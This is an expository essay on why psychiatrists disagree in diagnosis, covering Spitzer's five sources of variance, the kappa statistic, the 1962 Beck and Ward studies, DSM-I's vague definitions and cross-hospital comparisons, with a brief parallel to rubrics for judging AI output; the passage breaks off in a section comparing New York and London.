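# Criterion Variance and Observer Error in Psychiatric Diagnosis, with Lessons for Rubrics That Judge AI

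## How disagreement between psychiatrists is measured and divided by cause

Psychiatrists assign a patient's troubles to a named disorder mostly from what the patient tells them and how the patient behaves, and they use relatives and old records to fill the gaps. For most disorders, no blood test can check the diagnosis, so when two psychiatrists disagree, they usually have only their own judgement to settle the matter. They disagree often. *The Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited* (Aboraya, Rankin and colleagues, 2006) reviews four mid-century studies in which a second psychiatrist gave the same specific diagnosis for between half and 63% of patients.

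Researchers wanted to know why psychiatrists disagreed, because the remedy depends on the cause. Rewriting the definitions of disorders helps if they are vague or conflicting, but not if the definitions are fine and psychiatrists miss symptoms. American psychiatry mainly tried to improve the definitions. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association published the third edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-III), with explicit criteria for the major disorders. People who write rubrics, the written criteria by which a person or a model scores an AI system's output, face the same problem. When their judges disagree, they have to find out whether the criteria are unclear or the judges missed something in the output.

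Two psychiatrists see the same thirty-year-old man, who has been hearing a voice. The first sees him on Monday and diagnoses schizophrenia. The second sees him on Thursday and diagnoses bipolar disorder, an illness of depressions and manias (periods of racing energy and inflated mood). He may have been withdrawn on Monday and manic by Thursday. Or perhaps he was the same on both days, but only the second psychiatrist telephoned his sister, who described two weeks of almost no sleep and a spending spree. Perhaps both psychiatrists knew all this, but one took his fast, jumping talk for the disordered thinking of schizophrenia and the other took it for the rushing thoughts of mania. Or they may have agreed on every symptom but reached different diagnoses because one had learned that such a voice means schizophrenia and the other had learned that a voice heard only during mania does not. The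 hospital's statistics would look the same in all four cases.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which independent judges, or repeated judgments, give the same answer about the same case. Validity is the degree to which a judgment or category captures what it is meant to capture. Aboraya and colleagues give the example of a bathroom scale that always reads ten pounds too heavy, which is perfectly reliable but not valid.

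*Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V*, a review of psychiatric classification, states that reliability sets a ceiling for validity. Suppose two psychiatrists each decide whether 100 patients have schizophrenia, and they disagree about 20. One of them must be wrong about each of those 20, so together they have made at least 20 errors in 200 judgments, and their average accuracy is at most 90%. They may also both be wrong about some of the other 80 patients, so even perfect agreement would not show that their diagnoses were accurate.

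### Five sources of disagreement

In the 1970s, the American researchers Robert Spitzer (who later led the work on DSM-III), Jean Endicott and Eli Robins developed the usual scheme for classifying the causes of disagreement. They distinguished five "sources of variance", or reasons two diagnoses might differ. The definitions below follow *Diagnostic Stability of Psychiatric Disorders in Re-Admitted Psychiatric Patients in Kerman, Iran* (Alavi, Nakhaee and Sabahi, 2014), which briefly restates the scheme.

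*Subject variance* arises when the patient's condition changes between assessments. For example, a man arrives at hospital drunk, and three days later he is in the delirium of alcohol withdrawal. The admitting doctor and the ward doctor correctly give him different diagnoses.

*Occasion variance* arises when two psychiatrists see the same patient during different episodes of the same illness. A woman with bipolar disorder may be depressed in March and manic in June. A psychiatrist who meets her in March without knowing her history sees what looks like ordinary depression.

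*Information variance* arises when judges have different information about the same case. Aboraya and colleagues describe a patient who complains mainly of low mood at one visit and of nightmares and flashbacks of past abuse at another. A clinician in a hurry, who asks only about the complaint that brought the patient in, will diagnose major depression at the first visit and post-traumatic stress disorder at the second. Without further questions, the clinician cannot tell whether the patient has one disorder or both. Information also varies with the informant. When dementia is suspected, a daughter who lives with the patient and a son who phones once a week will give the doctor rather different accounts.

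*Observation variance* arises when judges shown the same thing notice or interpret it differently. For example, one psychiatrist might notice that the patient keeps pausing as though listening to someone, while another misses it because they are looking at the notes. When a patient reports a hallucination, a clinician trained to think about childhood development might interpret it as an after-effect of abuse, while a biologically minded colleague sees a sign of schizophrenia.

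*Criterion variance* arises when judges use different rules to reach a verdict from the same information. Suppose two psychiatrists both record that a patient has felt low for ten days, sleeps badly, has lost weight, cannot concentrate and feels worthless. One follows the DSM in requiring two weeks of symptoms before diagnosing a major depressive episode. The other doesn't require two weeks, so they disagree on the diagnosis.

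Observer error is the part of disagreement caused by a judge's own mistakes. Subject and occasion variance involve no mistake by anyone. Neither does pure criterion variance, because each psychiatrist has applied a rule correctly and they disagree only because the rules differ. Observation variance is the core of observer error when one psychiatrist has missed or misread something, but sometimes the evidence supports two readings. Information variance is observer error if, for example, a psychiatrist never asked about mania, but not if the psychiatrist asked and the patient lied.

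The scheme has no separate category for observer errors in which a psychiatrist misapplies a rule they accept. For example, a psychiatrist who knows and accepts the two-week rule might still diagnose depression at ten days through haste or a slip of memory. The records would look the same if the psychiatrist held a looser rule. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to ask for the psychiatrist's reasoning, or provide the written rule and see whether the diagnosis changes.

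Writers also draw the boundaries between sources of disagreement in different places. According to a review of their book *The Selling of DSM*, Stuart Kirk and Herb Kutchins, two critics of DSM-III, count differing interpretations of a patient's answers as information variance and differing opinions about how to interpret information as criterion variance. They add a list of clinicians' failings, including stereotypes, selective attention and illogic. Other researchers treat "interpretation variance" as a separate source. Percentages for criterion variance from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

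Spitzer, Endicott and Robins (1975), in *Clinical criteria for psychiatric diagnosis and DSM-III*, held that criterion variance, or differences in the rules for including and excluding patients, was the largest source of unreliability in psychiatry. A 1962 study gave this some support, attributing 62.5% of disagreements to the nomenclature, the official list of diagnoses with their descriptions. The claim was about psychiatrists who had little guidance beyond those descriptions. Hasin (2003) explains in *Classification of Alcohol Use Disorders* that the first two editions of the DSM gave a brief descriptive paragraph for each disorder, and clinicians judged how closely the patient resembled it. Judges who already share detailed rules have less room for criterion variance, so another source may be the largest for them.

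### Kappa

The obvious measure of reliability is the percentage of patients on whom two judges agree. When a disorder is rare, this makes judges look more reliable than they are. If two psychiatrists each diagnose schizophrenia in a random 5% of the same patients, they will agree on about 90.5% of them, nearly always because neither made the diagnosis.

The kappa coefficient, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

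kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two judges would agree if each gave diagnoses at random, at their own usual rate of yes and no. Kappa is 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance, 1 when they agree on every patient, and below 0 when they agree less often than they would by chance.

Suppose psychiatrists A and B each decide whether 100 patients have schizophrenia. Here are two possible results.

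| | Lopsided disagreement | Even disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 30 | 30 |
| Only A says yes | 20 | 10 |
| Only B says yes | 0 | 10 |
| Neither says yes | 50 | 50 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 52% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.58 |

In the lopsided case, A says yes to 50 patients and B to 30. By chance, they would both say yes to 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of patients and both say no to 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. In the even case, each says yes to 40 patients, chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58.

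Kappa is almost the same in both cases, though the disagreements may have very different causes. In the lopsided case, A diagnoses schizophrenia in every patient B does, and in 20 more. That is the pattern to expect if B follows a stricter rule, such as one that requires a longer illness. If both used the same rule, all 20 disagreements might vanish. The even case looks more like random error, with each psychiatrist occasionally missing or imagining something, and a new rule would do little to reduce it. Intraclass kappa, a close relative of kappa, is 0.58 in both cases because it calculates chance agreement from the judges' pooled rate of yes, which is 40% each time. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, describes intraclass kappa as critical to assessing the reliability of DSM-III.

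It helps to look beyond kappa at which way the disagreements fall, but the direction alone doesn't show whether the psychiatrists use different rules. If each of the 20 disagreements had been equally likely to fall either way, a 20 to 0 split in either direction would occur about once in 500,000 tries, so something systematic separates A from B, though it need not be the rule. B may have the same rule as A but habitually forget to ask about voices. B may also have seen all the patients second, after a week of treatment had reduced their symptoms or when they were tired of answering questions. An even split doesn't rule out different rules either. If A gives great weight to hallucinations and B gives great weight to a long decline, each will diagnose some patients the other doesn't, and the two groups could easily be the same size. A lopsided split is therefore a reason to read the notes or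 question the judges.

Kappa also depends on the base rate, the proportion of patients in the sample who have the disorder. Suppose two psychiatrists are each right 90% of the time, with ill and well patients alike, and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right (81% of patients) or both are wrong (1%), so observed agreement is 82% whatever the base rate. When half the patients are ill, each psychiatrist diagnoses the disorder in half of them, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64.

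If the same two psychiatrists see 1,000 patients at a clinic where 5% are ill, each recognises 45 of the 50 ill patients and wrongly diagnoses 95 of the 950 well ones. Each therefore diagnoses illness in 140 patients, or 14%. Chance agreement rises to 0.14 × 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.86, about 76%, and kappa falls to 0.25. Neither psychiatrist has become any worse, but most of their positive diagnoses are now false, and because they err independently, they seldom misdiagnose the same well patient.

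The same effect occurs in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (2026) describes a study in which two examiners judged from animals' eyes whether to allow breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of the 53 shared verdicts were "yes". If the shared verdicts were instead 27 "yes" and 26 "no", with the same seven disagreements, kappa would be 0.77. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives an extreme scenario in which kappa falls below zero while raw agreement stays high.

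Uebersax (1987) argues in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement* that correcting for base rates is not enough, because kappa depends just as much on how difficulty is spread among the patients. The calculation above assumed independent errors. If each psychiatrist has a 70% chance of detecting the illness in every ill patient, two psychiatrists will both detect it in 49% of them. If the chance is 50% for half the ill patients and 90% for the other half, the average is still 70%, but the two psychiatrists will both detect the illness in 53%.

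The effect can be much larger than that. In one of the models that Uebersax works through, clinicians are certain about plain cases and guess about the rest, saying yes as often as the disorder occurs in the sample. If half of the ill patients and 80% of the well ones are plain cases, kappa lies between 0.62 and 0.69 as the base rate runs from 10% to 90%. In another model there are no plain cases: every ill patient has a 50% chance of detection and every well patient an 80% chance of a correct all-clear. Kappa then never gets above 0.10. The models are simplified, and the clinicians in the former do get more patients right, since some of their guesses succeed. Still, it follows that a great many combinations of patients and clinicians can produce any given kappa, and that reasoning backwards from the number to the cause is impossible without further information. Comparing kappas for two different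 disorders, or for one disorder in two hospitals, is risky for the same reason. (Researchers' standards for an acceptable kappa have shifted over the decades as well, which makes the verbal labels "good" and "poor" less help than they seem.)

### Three ways to set up a study

Researchers cannot tell the cause of disagreement from the number alone, so identifying it depends largely on how they collect the pairs of diagnoses. They use three main designs, each of which allows different sources of variance.

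| Design | Subject and occasion | Information | Observation | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared or recorded interview | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separate interviews | Yes, more so after a longer gap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Written cases | No | No | In part | Yes |

In a shared interview, one psychiatrist questions the patient while another watches, and each writes down a diagnosis without consulting the other. In the recorded version, the second judge watches a video or listens to a tape. Both judges hear the same answers, so only observation and criterion variance remain as sources of disagreement. Both designs tend to make agreement look better than it would be in practice, because the observer never has to decide what to ask and can often guess the interviewer's thinking from the questions. For example, if the interviewer hears about a week of little sleep and immediately asks about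 spending sprees, the observer knows that the interviewer is considering mania.

In the separate-interview design, which researchers call test–retest, a second psychiatrist interviews the patient without knowing the first result. Hasin calls this the more common and more informative design, and *A Systematic Review of Sleep–Wake Disorder Diagnostic Criteria Reliability Studies* found repeated interviews in 11 of the 15 studies it covered. The design comes closest to answering a patient's question of whether another doctor would have made the same diagnosis. However, a low kappa from separate interviews is the hardest to interpret, because all five sources of disagreement can affect the result. A short gap between interviews limits real change in the patient, but it also makes the patient more likely to remember the earlier questions and give rehearsed answers.

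Written cases go to the other extreme. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) sent case descriptions to 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries of Europe and South America. Each doctor received two of nine cases at random and chose a diagnosis for each from a list of 30 taken from ICD-10, the tenth edition of the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases*. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.48. Alpha is similar to kappa but works with many judges who have each seen only some of the cases. Two doctors reading the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Years of experience made no significant difference.

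These patients could not change or tell anyone a different story, yet about 45% of pairs disagreed, which is strong evidence that better interviewing alone would not eliminate disagreement. The study cannot divide the remaining disagreement between observation and criterion variance. Although all the doctors worked in countries that officially use ICD-10, some may have diagnosed from their own idea of schizophrenia instead of applying the manual, so we cannot assume that they differed only in how they read the cases. The disagreements were clearly not random. For the bipolar case, 94% of doctors chose the diagnosis that the researchers had fixed beforehand, but for the three schizophrenia cases only 37% to 54% did, and many chose obsessive–compulsive disorder, personality disorder or bipolar disorder instead. Boberg and colleagues blame both the difficulty of assessing symptoms and ambiguities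 in the classification, and the study's design does not seem to allow a more specific conclusion.

Written cases also do part of the observer's work for the reader. Whoever writes "he pauses as if listening" has already noticed the pause and decided that it matters. Readers can still interpret the sentence differently, but they can't overlook the behaviour as a tired interviewer can, so the table has "in part" under observation.

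Researchers can learn more by examining each disagreement between separate interviews. *Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women* traced 73.2% of mismatched diagnoses under DSM-5, and 92.2% under ICD-11, to differences in what the women reported. Such disagreement is called "information variance", but some of it may reflect real changes in symptoms, since symptoms of this kind come and go and a woman near the diagnostic threshold may be above it one week and below it the next.

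The most careful attempt to count causes in this way is *Sources of unreliability in depression ratings* (2009). Two raters separately interviewed each of 30 patients on the same day, scored them on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, a standard measure of severity, and wrote down their reasons for each score. Independent assessors used these reasons, the transcripts and the videotapes to code the main cause of every discrepancy. Interpretation accounted for 39% of discrepancies, information for 30%, criteria for 27%, and observation in the narrow sense (what raters noticed and remembered) for 4%. This report counts interpretation as part of observation variance, which brings the share for observation to 43%. The ratings were severity scores, not diagnoses, and some discrepancies must have been hard to assign to one main cause.

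The study also compared three kinds of rater using the intraclass correlation, which, like kappa, equals 1 at perfect agreement. Experienced raters who had calibrated their scoring with one another reached 0.93, novices reached 0.77, and experienced raters who had never calibrated reached 0.55. With about ten patients per group, the exact figures deserve little weight, but the order is striking. The coded causes of disagreement help to explain it, because the calibrated raters had significantly less criterion variance than either of the other groups. Years of practice had apparently given the uncalibrated experienced raters firm but differing scoring habits.

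## The 1962 study that traced most disagreement to the diagnostic manual

American psychiatrists in the 1950s could form their own diagnostic habits because their official manual, the first edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM, 1952), left most decisions to them. The committee that wrote it was trying to solve a different problem, the lack of shared names for diagnoses. By 1948 at least three lists of diagnoses were in general use in the United States, and nearly every teaching centre had its own variant. One agency treated patients under one list, rated their disability under a second and kept its statistics under a third. During the Second World War, military psychiatrists had used a list meant for public mental hospitals, which did not suit about 90% of the men they saw.

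The committee tested its draft by sending out 520 questionnaires asking for opinions. Of the 241 people who replied in time, 93% approved of the draft in general. The foreword describes no trial in which two psychiatrists used the draft on the same patients.

### What the definitions left open

In part of one sentence, DSM-I describes the schizophrenic reactions as fundamental disturbances in the patient's grasp of reality and in forming concepts, and it lists a retreat from reality, "regressive trends", bizarre behaviour, disturbed thinking, delusions and hallucinations. It does not state how many of these a patient must have, for how long, or whether any is essential. The affective disorders involve a severe disturbance of mood, with changes in thought and behaviour that fit the mood. Suppose a woman has been profoundly depressed for a month, believes that her neighbours are poisoning her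 and no longer sees her friends. Her mood suggests an affective disorder, while her delusion and withdrawal suggest schizophrenia. A psychiatrist will diagnose an affective disorder if he or she thinks that a depressed person might well expect to be poisoned, and schizophrenia if the idea seems bizarre.

The difficulty was worse for the psychoneurotic disorders because their definition depended on something nobody could observe. Their chief feature was anxiety, which the patient either felt directly or controlled automatically through defences such as depression. To diagnose a depressed man with one of these disorders, a psychiatrist had to infer that his depression was controlling an anxiety he might not feel. Two psychiatrists with different views of the unconscious could both follow the definition and still disagree.

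Some of the vagueness was deliberate. The committee divided mental deficiency into mild, moderate and severe but refused to set IQ limits, because it considered "such arbitrary usage of a variable measure" unjustifiable in clinical work. It had a point: if the limit is 70, a patient who scores 69 one week and 72 the next changes category without having changed much. But leaving out the number doesn't make the scores steadier, and it adds a second source of disagreement because each psychiatrist can adopt a different limit.

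The definitions were firmer for disorders caused by brain damage. The committee listed five impairments (of orientation, memory, intellect, judgment and emotional control) and noted that most of them usually occur together. It classified these disorders by cause, such as infection, alcohol or head injury, which a doctor could often establish separately.

### How often psychiatrists agreed

Ash's 1949 study of diagnostic agreement, which Blum cites in *Case Identification in Psychiatric Epidemiology*, predates DSM-I. Three psychiatrists in one clinic agreed on the major category of disorder for only 45% of the patients all three had seen, and on the specific diagnosis for 20%. These figures look worse than later ones partly because three people had to agree instead of two. If each psychiatrist independently reached the usual diagnosis at the same rate, and no two who departed from it ever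 agreed, 45% agreement among three corresponds to about 59% between two, and 20% to about 34%.

Aboraya and colleagues give the set-ups of four later studies, which the table adds to Ash's.

| Study | Psychiatrists and patients | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ash (1949) | Three psychiatrists in one clinic | 20% (all three) |
| Schmidt and Fonda (1956) | Pairs, 426 state hospital patients | About 50% |
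| Kreitman (1961) | Pairs, 90 outpatients, about three days apart | 63% |
| Beck (1962) | Pairs, 153 outpatients | 54% |
| Sandifer (1964) | Ten experienced psychiatrists, 91 cases | 57% |

Ranking the studies by these percentages would be a mistake. Their patients differed, and psychiatrists agree more easily when a clinic sees many clear-cut cases or when they choose from a short list of diagnoses.

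Kappa deals with part of this problem. Spitzer and Fleiss (1974), in *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, applied it to six studies published between 1956 and 1972. Boberg and colleagues list three of the resulting values: 0.57 for schizophrenia, 0.45 for anxiety and 0.41 for affective disorders. Spitzer and Fleiss considered only values above 0.7 satisfactory.

To see what a kappa of 0.57 means, suppose two psychiatrists assess the same 100 patients and each diagnoses schizophrenia in 30. They will agree on whether schizophrenia is present for about 82 patients. However, about 39 patients will receive the diagnosis from at least one psychiatrist, and only 21 of those will receive it from both. A patient whom one psychiatrist diagnoses with schizophrenia would have a 70% chance of getting the same diagnosis from the other.

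These figures don't explain the disagreement, but a few studies from the same period offer clues. Blum describes a mental hospital where Mehlman distributed 597 patients among nine psychiatrists and another 1,358 among sixteen. The psychiatrists differed by much more than chance in how often they diagnosed organic rather than psychological disorders, and in how often they chose manic-depressive illness over schizophrenia. In a study of Marine Corps officer candidates, one psychiatrist most often called the men anxious, another compulsive, and a third schizoid or paranoid. So part of the disagreement came from psychiatrists' stable personal leanings, whether in the rules they used or in what they noticed.

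### Beck's 153 patients

Aaron Beck, the American psychiatrist who later developed cognitive therapy, reviewed the earlier systematic studies in the first part of *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (1962). He found methodological problems in all of them and judged their findings inconclusive. He proposed an experiment to measure how much each likely cause contributed to disagreement. It would systematically vary the psychiatrists' experience, the time between interviews, the use of information from outside the interview, and how finely the diagnostic categories were divided.

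In the second part of *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Beck, Ward and colleagues (1962) had pairs of psychiatrists examine 153 patients independently and diagnose them from the standard nomenclature. They tried to avoid anything that would artificially raise or lower agreement. The pairs gave the same specific diagnosis to 54% of patients, far more than chance would produce. Beck and colleagues considered this better than the results of comparable studies, although the Chichester psychiatrists in Kreitman's study had agreed more often.

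The psychiatrists also recorded how sure they were. When both were certain, they agreed in 81% of cases, significantly more often than in the rest. This is what one would expect if some patients are clear cases and others are not, as in the models that Uebersax later worked through. But in the remaining 19% of cases where both were certain, they gave different diagnoses, which hesitation over a borderline patient can't explain. Either they were working from different rules, or one of them had learned or noticed something that the other had not.

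Many of the disagreements were only partial. Each psychiatrist could give an alternative diagnosis as well as a preferred one, and when Beck and colleagues counted a match between either diagnosis from one psychiatrist and either from the other, agreement was 82%. If that figure holds for the whole series, then in 28 of every 46 disagreements, or about 61%, the two psychiatrists had considered the same diagnosis but had not both preferred it.

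Some of this gain is an artefact, since two guesses match more easily than one. With ten equally common diagnoses, two psychiatrists choosing at random would agree 10% of the time if each named one diagnosis and 38% of the time if each named two. The observed 82% is well above 38%, which suggests that many pairs had formed a similar impression of the patient.

The psychiatrists also rated each patient's depth of depression on a four-point scale, and the two ratings fell within one point of each other in 99% of cases. That is a very easy test, so the 99% is less impressive than it looks beside the 54%. Random ratings spread evenly over four points would fall within one point of each other about 63% of the time, and if most patients belonged in the two middle points, the figure could easily exceed 80%. The result does rule out the possibility that the psychiatrists formed wholly different impressions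 of the same patients, since they seldom or never disagreed about whether a patient was barely or profoundly depressed.

A survey that Blum describes supports the same conclusion. Five psychiatrists read written records on 50 adults and agreed almost uniformly that 30 of them were ill, but they did not agree at all on who was well. Leighton, who reported the survey, found that reliability improved when the raters stopped trying to agree on diagnoses and tried only to agree on who had symptoms. The diagnostic labels therefore probably caused some of the disagreement, but deciding whether someone has any symptoms is also easier because there are two possible answers instead of dozens.

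### Asking the psychiatrists why they disagreed

In 1962 the same five researchers published another paper, with Ward as first author, on the causes of diagnostic disagreement. According to Aboraya and colleagues, an experienced psychiatrist interviewed the patient, and a second psychiatrist interviewed the patient again after a few minutes' rest. The two psychiatrists then discussed their diagnoses and, if these differed, established why.

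They attributed 5% of disagreements to "inconstancy of the patient", 32.5% to inconstancy of the clinician and 62.5% to inadequacy of the nomenclature.

A patient is inconstant if, for example, he tells the first psychiatrist that he hears voices and denies it to the second twenty minutes later. Clinicians are inconstant if only one asks about periods of unusual energy, or if one interprets a flat manner as emotional emptiness and the other as tiredness.

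The psychiatrists had three kinds of complaint about the nomenclature. In some cases they thought the manual required impractically fine distinctions. DSM-I had increased the number of schizophrenic reactions to allow more detailed diagnosis, so two psychiatrists who agreed that a patient had schizophrenia could still choose different types. In other cases the psychiatrists felt forced to choose one main category for a patient who seemed to belong in two. For example, if a man has quarrelled with every employer since he was eighteen and has now developed severe anxiety, both psychiatrists may recognise both problems, but one makes the lifelong pattern the main diagnosis and the other chooses the anxiety. In the remaining cases they found the criteria unclear. For instance, DSM-I treats "severe" disturbance of mood as a mark of psychosis, while milder depression may be a neurotic defence,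 but gives no test of severity.

These complaints call for different remedies. If the criteria are unclear, a manual's editors can write clearer ones. If the trouble is having to choose one main category, they can let psychiatrists record two diagnoses or specify which takes precedence. But if a distinction is too fine for an interview to reveal, defining it more precisely may not help, and merging the categories would be better. Aboraya and colleagues observe that most patients do not fit the classic descriptions, so psychiatrists often have to choose arbitrarily, and that agreement rises when researchers remove the atypical cases. That doesn't help clinics, which have to treat the atypical patients too.

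### How much weight the percentages can bear

The percentages 5%, 32.5% and 62.5% can all be exact only if the number of disagreements was 40 or a multiple of 40. Beck's series contained only about 70 disagreements (46% of 153), so if Ward's cases came from that series, 40 is the only number that fits. A sample of 40 would leave considerable sampling uncertainty in the percentages.

| Agreed reason | Share | Disagreements out of 40 | 95% interval |
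|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 5% | 2 | 1% to 17% |
| Clinician | 32.5% | 13 | 20% to 48% |
| Nomenclature | 62.5% | 25 | 47% to 76% |

The nomenclature could therefore have been responsible for anywhere from slightly under half to three-quarters of such disagreements. Even these intervals are too narrow if a few psychiatrists took part in most of the pairs, because one persistent disagreement between two colleagues could then account for several of the 40 cases. If the researchers assigned reasons to 40 of about 70 disagreements, how they chose those 40 also matters. Pairs who had a lot to discuss may have been more likely to be included than pairs where one psychiatrist had simply made a mistake.

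The main difficulty is that the percentages are shares of disagreements, which a larger sample would not have changed. They do not measure how strongly each cause affects diagnosis, and a cause's share can rise or fall while the cause itself stays the same. Suppose a vague manual leads psychiatrists to disagree about 25 patients in every 100. If they are careful and their errors add 10 disagreements, the manual accounts for 25 out of 35, or 71%. If they are hurried and their errors add 40, the same manual accounts for 25 out of 65, or 38%. The psychiatrist who went first in each of Ward's pairs was experienced and knew that a colleague was about to check the diagnosis. Psychiatrists on a busy admissions ward would probably have made more errors, so the manual's share would have been smaller there, even though its definitions were just as vague.

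The patient's share depends on the design in the same way, and 5% is about right for a gap of a few minutes. Longer gaps can give very different results. Masserman and Carmichael, whose 1938 study Blum summarises, re-examined 100 hospital patients after a year and found that 41% needed a major revision of their diagnosis. Some of those patients must have changed, and the researchers had also learned much more about them in the meantime. Masserman and Carmichael suggested that either the original diagnoses had been grossly wrong or the diagnostic concepts were of little value, but they had no way to tell which.

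Kreitman, Sainsbury and colleagues (1961) also investigated why psychiatrists disagree, in *The Reliability of Psychiatric Assessment*. They had been comparing hospital and community care in Chichester and needed to know how reliable the assessments were, so they studied reliability under ordinary National Health Service conditions. Their psychiatrists saw each patient about three days apart. Patients had more time to change or alter their stories than in Ward's study, where the interviews were a few minutes apart, yet agreement was 63%, against 54% in Beck's series. Some other difference between the studies must have mattered more than the extra time. Colleagues in one local service may have come to share unwritten rules, which would reduce criterion variance without any improvement in the manual. The patients may also have been easier to diagnose.

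Ward's method has a blind spot as well. Only disagreements received a reason, so mistakes that both psychiatrists made never entered the count. If neither asked a depressed woman about past mania, both diagnosed depression and the researchers recorded an agreement. The clinicians' share therefore covers only those errors that one member of the pair avoided. (The nomenclature can mislead two people in the same direction too, but vague wording seems more likely to scatter diagnoses than to shift them together.)

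The psychiatrists who disagreed about a diagnosis also decided what had caused the disagreement. Each pair had to agree on an explanation, knowing that one of them might have missed something. Blaming the manual embarrassed neither of them, and DSM-I's definitions were so loose that they could nearly always do so, whatever had actually happened. They need not have been dishonest. People who have reached a diagnosis in good faith tend to find their own reasoning sensible, and if both lines of reasoning seem sensible, the definition seems to be at fault.

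Memory also limits what such a meeting can uncover. Blum describes work by Brody, Newman and Redlich, who compared psychiatrists' accounts of their sessions with tape recordings and found that even the best note-takers missed critical material. A psychiatrist who never noticed that the patient hesitated before answering can't offer this as the reason for a disagreement. The pair will then look for the cause among the things they do remember, such as the wording of the manual. The independent assessors in the 2009 study of depression ratings, who had recordings, attributed only 27% of discrepancies to criteria. This isn't a direct check on Ward's figure, because the 2009 raters were scoring severity on an established scale, which gave them less room to disagree about rules.

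The line between the clinician's share and the nomenclature's is also unclear. Suppose both psychiatrists record hallucinations and low mood in the same patient, but one gives more weight to the hallucinations. This might count as inconstancy of the clinician, because the two weighed the evidence differently, or equally as a defect of the nomenclature, because DSM-I contains no instructions for weighing it. Under the five-source scheme it would be criterion variance. If Ward's pairs sometimes attributed such disagreements to the clinician, the 62.5% attributed to the nomenclature is too low, so not every flaw in the study understates the clinicians' share.

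A firmer answer would have required an experiment like the one Beck proposed in his critique, with one addition. Researchers could have given half of the pairs the manual and the other half explicit rules, kept everything else the same and compared agreement. Ward's study suggests only an upper limit on what such rules might have achieved. If its shares applied to all of Beck's patients, then the psychiatrists disagreed about 46 of every 100 patients: 29 because of the nomenclature, 15 because of the clinicians and 2 because of the patient. A perfect nomenclature would then have raised agreement from 54% to about 83%. That estimate is optimistic because each disagreement was assigned one main reason, and some pairs who disagreed mainly because of the nomenclature might have disagreed anyway.

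Evidence besides Ward's percentages counts against DSM-I. Its definitions leave out information that a psychiatrist would need to apply them consistently, and Beck's psychiatrists often listed the same diagnosis but ranked it differently. It is reasonable to believe that the manual caused a large part of the disagreement. The evidence is much weaker for the 1975 claim by Spitzer, Endicott and Robins that the manual was the largest source of disagreement in psychiatry as a whole.

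The share of disagreements attributed to clinicians, about a third, is in some ways the more solid finding. The psychiatrists could easily have blamed the manual, yet they attributed 13 of 40 disagreements to themselves or each other, and they could not count errors that they shared or had never noticed. Clearer definitions would not have made two psychiatrists ask the same questions. Beck and colleagues evidently saw this, since they suggested improving diagnosis through better training in diagnostic skills, a search for defects in existing interviewing techniques, and more uniform clinical procedures.

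## Comparisons of hospitals and countries: similar patients, different diagnoses

Ward's percentages came from psychiatrists explaining their own disagreements. Researchers can avoid relying on such explanations by comparing groups of patients. If two psychiatrists treat similar groups and one diagnoses schizophrenia far more often, the psychiatrists must differ in some lasting way, because occasional slips would mostly cancel out over a hundred patients.

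Comparing diagnosis rates also sets a minimum for disagreement, even though the psychiatrists see different patients. If one psychiatrist diagnoses schizophrenia in 60% of patients and another in 30% of a comparable group, they would have disagreed about at least 30% of patients had they both seen the same ones. Equal percentages don't establish agreement, because two psychiatrists can each diagnose schizophrenia in 30% of the same patients but pick out different people.

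### Similar wards in one hospital

Pasamanick and colleagues (1959), in *Psychiatric Orientation and Its Relation to Diagnosis and Treatment*, compared similar wards of one mental hospital whose psychiatrists belonged to different schools of thought. The mix of diagnoses differed so much that one psychiatrist could call nearly all of his patients schizophrenic while an equally competent colleague called a comparable group psychoneurotic. Treatment also tended to follow the psychiatrist's school.

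Each patient had only one psychiatrist, so the argument depends on the groups being comparable. The psychiatrists differed mainly in how often they diagnosed schizophrenia, neurosis and character disorders, and much less in how often they diagnosed illnesses with a clear organic cause. This supports the assumption that the groups were comparable, because if the wards had received different mixtures of patients, the organic diagnoses would probably have differed too. The check is imperfect, because a ward could receive extra patients with schizophrenia and the usual number with brain damage.

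The psychiatrists most committed to psychoanalysis diagnosed schizophrenia least often. Pasamanick and colleagues suggested that analysts cared less about diagnosis in general, because they thought a label discouraged fuller exploration of the patient's mind, and that they were reluctant to attach a label that could harm the patient. That reluctance does not fit neatly into the five sources of disagreement. A psychiatrist may believe that a patient fits the description of schizophrenia and still record a less harmful diagnosis. In practice he applies a stricter rule than his colleagues, and a clearer definition would not remove his reason for doing so.

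The study explained the differences by suggesting that clinicians may notice and emphasise the characteristics that matter to their own school and overlook the rest. This is observation variance as much as criterion variance, so the study did not show that only the rules differed. It still proposed a better nomenclature as the remedy, with objective and measurable criteria, 21 years before DSM-III.

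### New York and London

National statistics showed the same problem on a larger scale. *Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry* (Little, 1969) cites figures that Kramer presented in 1961. After adjustment for age, the rate of first admissions for schizophrenia was about 50% higher in the United States than in England and Wales. The rate for manic-depressive psychosis was nine times as high in England and Wales as in the United States.

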